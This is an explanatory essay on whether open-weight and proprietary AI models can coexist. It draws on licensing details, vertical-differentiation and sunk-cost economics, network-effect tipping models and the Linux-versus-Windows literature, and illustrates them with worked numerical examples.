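# Can open-weight and premium proprietary AI models coexist? Evidence from smartphones and other platform markets

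## What do "open" and "closed" mean, and what would count as coexistence?

Some companies that build large AI models release them as open models, files that anyone can download and run. Others keep their models closed and charge for access over the internet. Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed models, as Axios (2026) noted in July, and so does Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The strongest open models of 2026 have come mainly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. These often cost less to use than the best closed models, which raises the question of whether buyers will keep paying for both.

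In a July 2026 note, Deutsche Bank analyst Adrian Cox compared the rivalry between open and closed AI models with two older ones. VHS and Betamax were incompatible formats for home video cassettes, and their contest ended when Betamax disappeared. Apple's iPhone and phones that run Google's Android system have sold side by side for years. Cox thought AI was more likely to follow the phones, as Ma reported in *The war between competing AI models could end up more like Apple* (2026). Whether he is right depends partly on what "open" and "coexistence" mean. People use "open" for several different arrangements, and two products can stay on sale together for a long time while one is gradually disappearing from the market.

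### What an open-weight model includes

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer chooses a design, called the architecture, and then trains the model on vast amounts of text, which adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. Running the trained model is called inference, and sellers charge for it by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a word or part of one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

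An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters other people can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. Someone with a copy can run it without telling the maker, train it further on their own documents (fine-tuning), and keep using it after the maker stops supporting it. The weights alone are not enough to rebuild it from scratch. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, likens such a release to a cake without the recipe, where the recipient can add icing but cannot change what went into the batter.

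Open-source software comes with the source code that people wrote to make it. Other programmers can read and alter the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, and can reliably rebuild the working program from it. A model's weights are not source code in this sense, because nobody wrote them and reading them explains very little. The European Open Source AI Index calls them "the most inscrutable component" of a model.

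The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private where the law forbids sharing it, as with medical records. When volunteers tried the draft definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had restrictive terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* describes these results as part of drafting the definition, not as certifications.

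Most well-known "open" models fall short of that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that shipped the data recipe the definition asks for. Putting an approved open-source licence on the weights is not enough, because a developer can still withhold the training code and any account of the data, as the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also points out. But Marcus names OLMo, from the research institute AllenAI, and Nvidia's Nemotron as models that come with their training data and recipes.

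Specialists disagree about which models count as open. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, wants the training data to be public, along with the architecture, code and weights. The Open Source Initiative argues that requiring public training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on freely shareable data. RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, prefers a four-step scale, from models with every component open down to "weights available" models whose licences restrict use.

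The dispute matters less for competition between sellers than it might seem, because a second company can undercut the first as soon as it has the weights and a licence to sell access. The missing training data and code matter later, if the maker stops developing the model. Other people can still adapt the last version, but to train a successor from scratch they need data, training code and a great deal of computing power. Linux programmers can continue development from the source code without any particular company. An open-weight model therefore depends on its maker's continued spending much more than the comparison with open-source software suggests.

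"Open" also describes a release better than it describes a company, because one company can keep some models closed and release others under different licences. OpenAI eventually published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* treats this sequence as the classic case. Alibaba released its small Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions. The much larger Qwen3.8-Max carries a commercial restriction that starts at $50 million of revenue, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Both Alibaba models are open-weight, since outsiders can download and run them.

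### Who earns money when someone uses a model

Suppose a law firm subscribes to a contract-review tool that relies on Kimi K3. Up to three businesses earn money from that subscription. The application builder designed the tool and collects the fee. An inference host, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them, charges the builder for each token. Moonshot, which paid to train the model, might receive a share.

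Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* distinguishes between hosts and resellers, both of which sell access to models. A host loads the weights onto its own chips, tunes the system and pays the running cost of every request. A reseller forwards requests to another company's computers and earns the difference between the price it pays and the price it charges. One company can fill several roles, and Moonshot itself sells access to K3 in competition with outside hosts.

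What reaches the maker depends on the licence. Under Apache 2.0 a host owes the maker nothing. The K3 licence, printed on the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, treats the three roles differently:

- A company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
- An application builder that only embeds the model in its own product does not count as a host. If the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, it must display the name "Kimi K3".
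- A company that uses the model purely internally is free of both requirements.

According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform already exceeds the $20 million threshold. Moonshot has tried to earn money from that clause. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in August 2026 Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what the three companies would earn from K3 services, though the talks were at an early stage. On a $15 sale, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 and leave the host $10.50 to pay for chips, electricity and staff.

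A maker that collects no such share needs another reason to publish its model. Often it sells a complement, a product that people buy more of when another product is cheap. Nvidia sells more chips if good models are free to download, and Alibaba can hope to rent out more of its cloud. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model".

With a closed model the chain is shorter, because only the maker or a partner it has licensed can run the model. Only Google and hosts it approves can run Gemini Flash-Lite, for example, according to the comparison site modelcompare.dev in *Gemini Flash-Lite Latest*. Application builders can still build on a closed model and keep their own margin, but they must buy every token from the maker or a licensed partner, and no independent host can offer the same model for less. The maker can also withdraw the model, or a government can make it do so, whereas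 a downloaded copy of an open-weight model would keep running. Ma recounts that US restrictions took Anthropic's most powerful Claude models away from users for several weeks in 2026.

Both open and closed models can serve as platforms, which are products that other firms build on, as app developers build on a phone's operating system. A platform's sponsor is the company that pays for it and steers it, even if others may use it freely. Google is Android's sponsor, and Moonshot is Kimi's.

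### Open does not mean low-end

An open-weight model can cost more to use than a closed one, as prices from July 2026 show. Seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, offered the open-weight Kimi K3, and Willison found that most of them charged the same as Moonshot: $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.10 and $0.40, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite API Pricing Calculator*. A job that used a million tokens each way would have cost $18 on Kimi K3 and 50 cents on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The same job would have cost $1.75 on Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at the $0.25 and $1.50 given in CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing*.

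K3 competes with the most capable models in the world, though RedMonk estimates that it costs about a third as much as one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Flash-Lite is for simple work in bulk. A model's capability and the computing it takes to run can affect its price far more than the terms of its release, so openness and price need separate columns. Likewise, Android phones can be expensive or cheap.

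A model that is free to download still costs money to use. Few teams can run a 2.4-trillion-parameter model themselves, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out, so most users will benefit from such a release only through competition among the companies that host it.

Strong sales of inexpensive AI are, on their own, weak evidence about the prospects of open-weight models. If cheap closed models took every buyer from open-weight ones, the low end of the market would still be thriving without any open-weight models.

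### A test for coexistence

Coexistence means that both tiers keep enough buyers, and enough money to fund new versions, over several product generations.

Coexistence requires that buyers be choosing current products. This matters especially for open weights, because copies of a model published in 2026 could still be running in 2036, long after its maker had closed, just as an old Betamax recorder may still play tapes. Continued use of old versions is evidence that they were once good, but not that the open tier survives. A maker that stays in business by no longer publishing its weights has not kept the open tier going either.

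The test includes funding because training is expensive and an open-weight maker gives away the result. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." The money need not come from selling the model. It can come from a chipmaker that wants to sell chips, or from a government, provided that the funder has a reason to pay for the next model too. Investors' money is weaker evidence, since they pay in the hope of profits that have yet to appear.

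A tier has "enough" sales if they pay for its next model, whatever its share of the market. That could take 5% of all sales for one tier and more than half for another.

Several generations of AI models may take several years, since Moonshot released its K2 model in July 2025 and K3 a year later. RedMonk dates the real start of the race to December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an impressive model. Because two years is a short record, older markets that have gone through many more generations can provide some of the missing evidence.

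Which tier is ahead can depend on whether we measure its share of units, spending or profit. For phones, unit share is the share of handsets sold. The nearest equivalent for AI models is usage share, a tier's share of all tokens processed. Spending share is its share of all the money buyers pay, and profit share is its share of what remains after costs. A hypothetical market with one open-weight model and one closed model shows how far these shares can differ.

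| Invented figures for one year | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 80 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $16 |
| Money paid by buyers | $80 million | $320 million |
| Cost of running the model | $60 million | $140 million |
| Profit before training | $20 million | $180 million |
| Cost of training the next model | $15 million | $200 million |
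| Left after training | $5 million | –$20 million |

The open-weight model has 80% of the usage, 20% of the spending and 10% of the profit before training costs, so either product could accurately be called the winner, depending on the measure. The open-weight model's profit is enough to train its successor. The proprietary model earns the other 90% but falls $20 million short, because its next model costs much more to train. Anyone comparing profits in this business therefore has to say whether the figures include training costs.

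Even these numbers leave out some use. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers pays for chips and electricity but buys no tokens, so its use doesn't appear in any seller's accounts. Counts based on sales will therefore understate the use of open-weight models, by an amount that is hard to know.

The table also treats the open tier as a single business, although hosts and makers are usually different companies. Suppose outside hosts make all the sales. Under a licence like Apache 2.0, they keep the whole $20 million, and the maker has to find its $15 million elsewhere. If the licence gave the maker a fifth of the hosts' revenue, it would receive $16 million, just over the $15 million it needs, and the hosts would keep $4 million. At 30%, the most that Moonshot has sought, the maker would be due $24 million, and the hosts would lose money unless they raised their prices or cut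 their costs.

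## When can a premium product survive beside a cheap or free one?

A closed model that costs more than an open-weight one needs buyers who think the difference is worth paying for, and enough of them to fund its successor. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s as a case of vertical differentiation, in which all buyers agree which product is better but disagree about how much the difference in quality is worth.

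Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, illustrate two kinds of product differentiation with two shops on a valley road. If both shops stand among the houses, each is closer to some residents, so people disagree about which is better. Economists call this horizontal differentiation. If both shops instead stand past the last house at the same end of the valley, everyone prefers the nearer one, and the farther shop can sell only by charging less. In general, the seller of a low-quality product depends on customers who have less money or care less about quality.

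AI models differ both vertically, in quality, and horizontally, in how well they suit different users' tastes. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) emphasizes horizontal differences, because a provider without the most capable model can still charge a markup if some people prefer its model. The theory below ranks products only by quality, so it probably understates how many models can survive.

### Why sellers choose different qualities

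Two sellers of identical products can compete only on price. Each gains by undercutting the other, until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit, leaving nothing for development. A difference in quality eases this price competition for both sellers.

Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *Price competition, quality and income disparities*, analysed two firms that competed only on price, with products of fixed quality that cost nothing to supply. Buyers had the same tastes but different incomes. One of the results, as Chatterjee and Raychaudhuri (2004) recount in *Product Quality, Income Inequality and Market Structure*, is that the low-quality product disappears if incomes become equal enough. When buyers have similar incomes, the firm with the better product earns the most by setting a price that all of them will pay.

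Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, let firms choose quality too. In their model, firms decide whether to enter the market, then choose a quality, then set a price. Firms can change prices faster than products, so each chooses its quality in anticipation of the price competition that will follow. With two firms in the market, one chooses the highest quality available and the other deliberately chooses a lower one. Both make a profit, and both earn more if the better product improves further, because a wider quality gap softens price competition.

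A third firm would end this arrangement. The worst of three products would have no customers, so all three firms would move to the top quality and the price would fall to zero. Potential entrants foresee this, so only two enter. The limit of two assumes that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. With a wider range of incomes, more products could find buyers, but Shaked and Sutton could not show that firms would still choose different qualities.

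### A worked example

In a simpler version of the problem, the open product is free and has quality 0.7, while the closed one has quality 1 and costs nothing to run. Buyers' taste for quality, *t*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer gains *t* times quality, minus the price. This description of buyers follows Mussa and Rosen's 1978 article on how a monopolist should price goods of different quality.

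A buyer with taste *t* gets 0.7*t* from the open product and *t* − *p* from the closed one at price *p*, so the closed product is the better deal for anyone whose 0.3*t* exceeds *p*. The closed firm's best price is 0.15. At that price it sells to everyone with a taste above 0.5, which is half the buyers, and earns 0.075 per potential buyer. It would sell to 60% of buyers at 0.12 and 40% at 0.18, but either way it would earn only 0.072 per potential buyer.

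The same steps work for any numbers. Let *g* be the quality gap between the two products and *c* the closed firm's cost of serving one customer:

- The closed firm's share of buyers is 1 − *p*/*g*.
- Its profit per potential buyer is (*p* − *c*)(1 − *p*/*g*).
- A higher price earns more per sale and loses sales, and the two effects balance at *p* = (*g* + *c*)/2.
- At that price its share is (*g* − *c*)/2*g* and its profit per potential buyer is (*g* − *c*)²/4*g*.

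To last, the closed firm must also pay for its next version. If *M* is the number of potential buyers and *F* is the cost of developing the successor, the firm survives when

*M* × (*g* − *c*)²/4*g* ≥ *F*.

The last column of the table applies this condition to a successor that costs $3 billion, where one unit of money in the example equals $1,000. Each potential buyer makes one purchase per product generation.

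| Quality gap | Running cost | Best price | Closed firm's share | Profit per potential buyer | Potential buyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.075 | 40 million |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.025 | 120 million |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 40% | 0.048 | 62.5 million |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 20% | 0.004 | 750 million |

When running the product costs nothing, narrowing the gap *g* from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the closed firm's profit to a third of its earlier level. The firm still has half the buyers, so user counts would not show the loss. With a running cost of 0.06, the same narrowing halves the firm's share and cuts its profit to a twelfth. The firm cannot charge less than its running cost without losing money, and the narrower gap limits how much more than that it can charge. Once the gap is no bigger than the running cost, no price is profitable, because even the keenest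 buyer would pay at most *g* for the better product.

Without the free rival, buyers would choose between the closed product and nothing, so *g* would be 1. The closed firm would charge 0.50 and still sell to half the buyers, earning an average of 0.25 per potential buyer. Even at the wide gap, then, a free product of quality 0.7 takes away 70% of the closed firm's profit without taking any of its customers. In practice, a free rival need not force the price down. Lanzi, in *Competition and open source with perfect software compatibility*, also accounts for users' experience with each program and the size of its user base, and finds that the price cut depends on both.

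The formulas also cover an open model that costs money to run, provided that hosts sell it at cost. In that case, *c* is the closed model's running cost minus the open model's, and the closed firm charges the formula's price plus the host's price. Suppose a host charges 0.10 and the closed model costs 0.16 to run. The closed firm then charges 0.28. It serves 40% of buyers and earns 0.048 per potential buyer, as in the third row of the table, but about 14% of buyers now find neither model worth its price. If the closed firm's running cost were lower than the hosts', *c* would be negative and the firm could win more than half the market. Better chips or more efficient software can therefore protect a premium maker almost as well as a better model can.

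### When better quality comes mainly from development spending

*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) showed that a market with ten times as many buyers may not have room for more premium makers. The result requires that all buyers would choose the best product if every product sold at its running cost. They would do so where a better product costs hardly any more to run. Competition among the few best products then pushes prices so low that nobody wants a worse product at any price that covers its running cost. The number of firms that survive depends on how widely buyers' incomes or tastes vary, so adding more buyers of the same kinds makes no difference. Shaked and Sutton call such a market a natural oligopoly and expect to find it where quality comes mainly from research and development or other fixed costs.

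*Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compared restaurants and newspapers across US urban areas. Better restaurants spend more on every meal, and larger cities had a wider range of restaurant quality, with each restaurant keeping a small share of the market. A newspaper improves by spending more on its content, which costs the same however many copies it sells. Larger cities had better papers on average, but the market did not split among more and more of them.

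AI models have both kinds of cost. Training is like the newspaper's spending on content, while inference adds to the cost of every sale, like the restaurant's ingredients. The more makers rely on training rather than extra computing per answer to improve their models, the stronger the case for expecting only a few premium makers.

The worked example does not meet the conditions for a natural oligopoly. Shaked and Sutton point out that when running costs are zero and some buyers put no value on quality, any number of products can survive, with each newcomer entering at a lower quality than the existing ones. Adding a running cost does not make buyers agree on which product to choose either. At the wide gap, with the closed product sold at its cost of 0.06, a fifth of buyers would still prefer the free one. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* models this exception, with buyers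 who differ so much in what they will pay that the number of firms grows with the market. The number of firms is therefore limited only if even the least interested buyers care somewhat about quality.

So far the cost of a successor, *F*, has been a given number, but in practice each firm decides how much to spend on development. Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, which covers twenty food and drink markets in six countries, builds a theory around that decision. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover after spending it. Some sunk costs, such as the cost of a basic factory, are much the same for every entrant. Sutton calls a sunk cost endogenous when the firm chooses its size and higher spending makes buyers willing to pay more, as advertising and research can.

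The reward for a better product grows with the number of people who might buy it, so firms in larger markets spend more on quality. *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) sets out the theorem Sutton drew from this, that at least one firm will hold some minimum share of sales however large the market grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm that spends three times as much on development as any rival can always earn at least 30% of the market's total sales, before paying for development. If every firm had less than 10% of sales, none could afford to spend 10% of the market's sales on development. A newcomer could then triple the largest budget for less than 30% of the market's sales and make a profit. A market made up only of small firms would therefore not last, and at least one firm must hold 10% or more, whether the market is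 worth $1 billion or $1 trillion.

The theorem gives only a minimum for the largest firm's share of sales. The largest firm in that market might have 10% or 90%, and Sutton's theory doesn't predict which.

Evidence from several industries fits the theory reasonably well. Ellickson compared supermarkets, which invest heavily in store size and product range, with small grocery stores, which compete mainly on location. As local markets grew, the combined share of the four largest supermarket firms levelled off above 30% even in the least concentrated places, while the equivalent share for grocery stores fell below 10%. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, also found that industries with endogenous sunk costs had higher minimum concentration, which fell more slowly as markets grew. But the sellers in these studies generally depended on revenue from the products they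 sold, and the maker of an open-weight model may not.

According to the theory, a growing market is only partly reassuring for closed AI makers, because *M* and *F* tend to rise together. If the number of buyers grows tenfold and every maker responds by increasing its training budget tenfold, survival is no easier than before.

### When the cheap product does not have to make money

In the 1982 theory, both firms need to profit from what they sell, so the weaker one charges for its product and keeps its quality well below the leader's to avoid a price war. A company that gives its model away to sell chips or cloud services doesn't need to do either.

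In the worked example, if the maker of the 0.7-quality product also sets its most profitable price, that price is 35% of the closed firm's. The closed firm's most profitable price is half the sum of 0.3 and the cheaper product's price. Both conditions hold when the cheaper product is priced at about 0.06 and the closed firm's at about 0.18. If the cheaper product's maker can also choose its quality, it earns the most at a quality of about 0.57. The table assumes zero running costs.

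| Maker of the cheap product | Its quality | Its price | Closed firm's price | Closed firm's share | Closed firm's profit per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks profit and chooses its quality | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 58% | 0.146 |
| Seeks profit at a given quality | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 61% | 0.110 |
| Gives the product away | 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.075 |
| Gives away a better product | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.025 |

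If a rival with a quality of 0.7 stops charging, the closed firm loses about a third of its profit, and it loses far more if the rival keeps improving. A profit-seeking firm would never raise its quality from 0.57 to 0.90, because its own profit would fall, but a sponsor that wants as many people as possible to use its model has good reason to.

The closed firm also cannot win a price war against a product whose maker does not depend on revenue from selling it. In *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006) study such a contest with Linux and Windows in mind, and include the advantage each system gains from past use.

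To survive, the open product also has to bring enough profit to its sponsor's other businesses to justify developing a successor. Suppose each user brings the sponsor $20 in extra chip or cloud profits, and half of 40 million potential buyers use the product. The sponsor gains $400 million, so it can justify spending up to that much on a successor. The closed firm in the same market has $3 billion to spend, so the open tier lasts only if the sponsor can keep its product at 0.7 on less than a seventh of that budget.

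Shaked and Sutton note that a few premium firms could coexist with any number of firms selling an identical, lower-quality product at cost. A market with many hosts of one open-weight model would look roughly like this. But hosts that sell at cost cannot recover even a small fixed expense, let alone the cost of training the model.

### How the result changes with the assumptions

The assumption that tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 matters a great deal. Suppose they run only from 0.6 to 1, so that nobody is indifferent to quality. The closed firm then makes the most profit by charging just under 0.18. Every buyer prefers its product at that price, so the open product has no users even though it is free. Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986) describe a similar price that keeps a rival out even if the rival charges nothing. In the worked example, the open product has no users whenever the least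 interested buyer values quality more than half as much as the most interested buyer.

Tastes may also cluster. If 80% of buyers have a taste of 0.1 and the other 20% have a taste of 1, the closed firm charges the keen buyers just under 0.3, sells to no one else and earns almost 0.06 per potential buyer. A premium product can then survive on a fifth of the market. If the gap narrows to 0.1, its share stays at 20% and its profit falls to about 0.02. The half share in the original example therefore depends on evenly spread tastes, but with no running cost, profit shrinks in proportion to the gap for any pattern of tastes.

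Chatterjee and Raychaudhuri assume many poor buyers and few rich ones, and find that raising the lowest incomes can drive out the low-quality firm because poorer buyers can then afford the better product. This can happen even as their measure of inequality rises. For AI models, the equivalent might be a rise in the value of the simplest jobs that businesses give them.

The example also assumes a constant gap, but real products keep improving. Suppose the gap starts at 0.3 when the closed firm launches a model and shrinks steadily to 0.1 by the time its successor is ready. With a running cost of 0.06, average profit over the period is about 0.025 per potential buyer, roughly half of what the firm earned at launch. In related work on AI, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that as open-weight models closed about half of their measured distance from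 the frontier, the share of demand going to the alternative to proprietary models rose from 19% to 39%, and proprietary models lost value faster.

A closed maker can try to widen the quality gap again. In a market of 40 million potential buyers with no running costs, an extra 0.1 of quality adds $1 billion to its profit, so it would pay up to that amount, though the money may not be enough to achieve the improvement. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the AI gap as narrow, with no sign that the closed frontier is pulling away. A given gap can also lose value if the cheap product becomes good enough for what most people need, which is the starting point of Clayton Christensen's theory of low-end disruption.

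Finally, the example has only one closed firm, while AI has several. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) instead assumes that the models have equal underlying capability, so as to study competition between close substitutes. Two closed firms with identical products of quality 1 and running costs of 0.06 would compete their prices down to 0.06. Together they would serve 80% of buyers at the wide gap, but they would make no profit to fund their next models.

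A small quality difference between closed firms protects their profits only a little. If a second closed product of quality 0.9 enters between the original pair, and running costs are again zero, the leader charges 0.06 and serves 60% of buyers. The second firm charges 0.02 and serves 30%, and the free product's share falls from half to 10%. Competition between closed makers can therefore shift usage from open to closed models, but it also cuts the closed makers' profits. With 40 million potential buyers, the leader's profit drops from $3 billion to $1.44 billion, and its closed rival earns $240 million. Even together, they earn too little to fund a $3 billion successor, which the leader could just afford before.

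## When do network effects leave room for only one platform?

In the models so far, a buyer cares only about a product's quality and price, not about how many other people use it. But many platforms become more useful as more people join them. When this effect is strong, one of two equally good platforms can end up with the whole market.

Network effects can be direct or indirect (Katz and Shapiro, 1994, *Systems Competition and Network Effects*). A network effect is direct when users benefit from one another's presence. A telephone, the example in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), is worth more to each owner when there are more people to call. An indirect network effect works through other products. A smartphone owner gains nothing directly when a stranger buys the same phone, but a large number of owners attracts app developers, whose apps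 attract more owners.

Tipping happens when a small lead grows until one platform has nearly everyone. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* points out that a company can gain a very large share this way without any misconduct.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose platforms A and B are equally good and cost the same. Each of 1,000 developers writes one app for one platform. In each round, developers split between the platforms in proportion to their current numbers of users, and then all the users choose again. Each app is worth 10 cents to a user. Users' personal preferences are spread evenly, from someone who would pay $50 extra for A over B to someone who would pay $50 extra for B over A.

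Platform A starts with 52% of users, so it gets 520 apps and B gets 480. A's 40 extra apps are worth $4 to each user, which wins over everyone who preferred B by less than $4. A's share rises to 54%, and the next round begins with a wider gap.

| Round | Apps on A | Apps on B | Value of A's extra apps | Users choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 480 | $4 | 54% |
| 2 | 540 | 460 | $8 | 58% |
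| 3 | 580 | 420 | $16 | 66% |
| 4 | 660 | 340 | $32 | 82% |
| 5 | 820 | 180 | $64 | 100% |

B could have caught up with A in the first round by charging $4 less, but by the fifth round it would need to charge $64 less. A company that expects tipping therefore has good reason to give up some profit early.

### What stops tipping

Stronger personal preferences can stop the process. If the keenest supporters of each platform would pay $200 extra for it, A's $4 advantage wins over very few people. A's share slips from 52% to 51% in the first round and then to 50.5%. In this example, the market tips only if the $100 value of all 1,000 apps exceeds the most that anyone would pay extra for their preferred platform.

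Network effects can still enlarge a lead that comes from better quality. Suppose those stronger preferences remain and A is also $40 better than B. A would have 60% of users if apps played no part, but with apps its share settles at 70%. Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2007), in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, measure tipping in a similar way, by comparing a market's expected concentration with what they would expect without indirect network effects. By this measure, a market can tip slightly while both platforms survive.

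Multihoming, or using or building for more than one platform, also weakens the process. Suppose preferences are the original $50, but 750 of the 1,000 developers write for both platforms. The other 250 split 130 to 120, so A has only ten extra apps, worth $1. Its share falls to 51% and keeps shrinking towards half. If every developer wrote for both, neither platform would have an advantage in apps.

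Tipping can also stop when users have enough software. If nobody cares about more than 300 apps, both platforms have enough in the first round, and A's lead disappears immediately. If users care about the first 600, the market still tips, but takes seven rounds instead of five.

Switching costs, the money, time and lost work involved in moving to another platform, can make a market either more stable or more likely to tip to a single platform. On their own, they tend to stabilize it, because the larger seller would rather charge its existing customers more than compete for new ones, and new customers tend to choose the smaller seller. Combined with network effects, they can encourage tipping by making an early lead last longer.

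*Reconsidering the Assumptions for Tipping in Network Markets* (2000) reviews twenty years of contests between technical standards and suggests cases where the assumptions behind tipping theory do not appear to hold.

### A paid platform against a free one

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat include network effects in their model of competition between Microsoft's Windows, a paid product, and Linux, a free one.

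Buyers in this model behave as they do in the worked example of a free and a closed product. If Windows is better than Linux by a gap *g* and costs *p*, its share of new users is 1 − *p*/*g*. But *g* now depends on each system's installed base, the users it has gathered in the past. A larger base brings more suggestions, bug reports and compatible software. It also makes the rival system less valuable, because outside developers have limited time.

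In each period of the model, a new group of users chooses between Windows and Linux. Windows starts ahead, but each Linux user improves Linux more than a Windows user improves Windows, partly because Linux users can change the code themselves. The model therefore measures Windows's lead as its installed base minus *s* times that of Linux, where *s* is greater than 1. Sales gradually stop counting toward the installed base as they age.

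If Microsoft cared only about current profit, it would charge half the gap and sell to half the new users. The other half would choose Linux, and with *s* equal to 3, each of them would count three times, so Windows's lead would shrink. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat conclude that Linux would eventually replace Windows if Microsoft kept pricing this way.

If Microsoft looks ahead, it charges less to protect its lead. If we ignore that the effect of past sales fades, it needs at least *s*/(1 + *s*) of new users to keep the lead from shrinking. The table shows what that would cost.

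| Weight of each Linux user (*s*) | Share of new users Windows needs | Highest price, as a share of the gap | Profit per new user, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 19% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

In the model, Windows can stay ahead however large *s* becomes, but the table shows that its price may have to be close to zero. The basic model has no development costs, and Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat acknowledge that adding a fixed cost makes Microsoft more likely to have to leave the market. If Windows stayed on sale but Microsoft could not pay for the next version, the test for coexistence would not be met.

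Windows can lose its place in the market even without development costs if the effect of its installed base fades quickly. If past sales lose 10% of their effect each year, Windows can build a base worth at most ten years of sales, even if it wins every new user forever. If it needs a lead worth twelve years of sales to match Linux in quality, it cannot hold that lead even by giving its product away, so it eventually has to leave. If it needs a lead worth only six years of sales, it can stay, and both systems survive.

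The other threat is a group of buyers who will use Linux whatever Windows costs, such as government offices ordered to do so. If *s* is 3 and 30% of new users are committed to Linux, Windows can win at most 70%, less than the 75% it needs to keep its lead from shrinking. If *s* is 9, a committed group of just over 10% is enough to shrink that lead.

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat looked for this effect in 22 countries. In the ten where government bodies appeared to promote open-source software, about three more Linux server systems shipped for every hundred Windows ones than in the other twelve, after allowing for income and piracy. This is weak evidence that the policies worked, because governments may promote Linux where it is already popular.

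Piracy can help Windows in this model, because people with illegal copies still add to its installed base. Across 45 countries in 2001, Linux did somewhat worse where piracy was more common, although the relationship was statistically weak. The maker of a paid platform can therefore defend against a free rival by giving some copies away.

Buyers who plan to keep a system for years also care about how good it will be later, so Microsoft can charge more today if Windows is widely expected to stay ahead, and has to charge less if people expect Linux to overtake it. Users can also be worse off when both systems survive. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat show that a Windows monopoly can produce more total benefit than competition if splitting developers between two systems makes Windows software much worse.

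### When the platform's owner also charges developers

A platform's owner can directly influence the supply of apps through the terms it offers developers. Economides and Katsamakas (2006), in *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms*, criticise the Linux and Windows model for leaving this out. In their model, the owner of a proprietary platform first sets a fee that an application's maker pays, or a subsidy that it receives, for each copy sold. The owner and the maker then set their prices to users at the same time. Game console makers often charge developers royalties, while Microsoft has given Windows developers free information and programming resources.

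Suppose 100 people would take the platform and 100 would take the application if both were free. Raising the price of either product by $1 loses one sale of that product and half a sale of the other. The paper's formulas then give a platform price of about $27 and an application price of $59, of which the developer pays the platform's owner $32. If instead 200 people would take the platform when both are free, its owner charges $94 for it and pays the developer about $1.50 per copy of the application, whose price falls to $26. The owner subsidizes the developer because cheap applications now help sell a much more profitable platform.

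In this model, an open platform charges neither users nor developers, though its applications can still be proprietary. In both versions of the example, the application's maker earns about $740 on the proprietary platform and $2,500 on a free one, if users can adopt the free one at no extra cost. Because developers earn more on the open platform, more of them enter, and it ends up with a greater variety of applications.

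The owner of a proprietary platform can charge users more as the number of applications grows, but nobody collects that extra value when the platform is free. Economides and Katsamakas find that when users care strongly about variety, a proprietary platform and its applications together earn more profit than an open platform and its applications.

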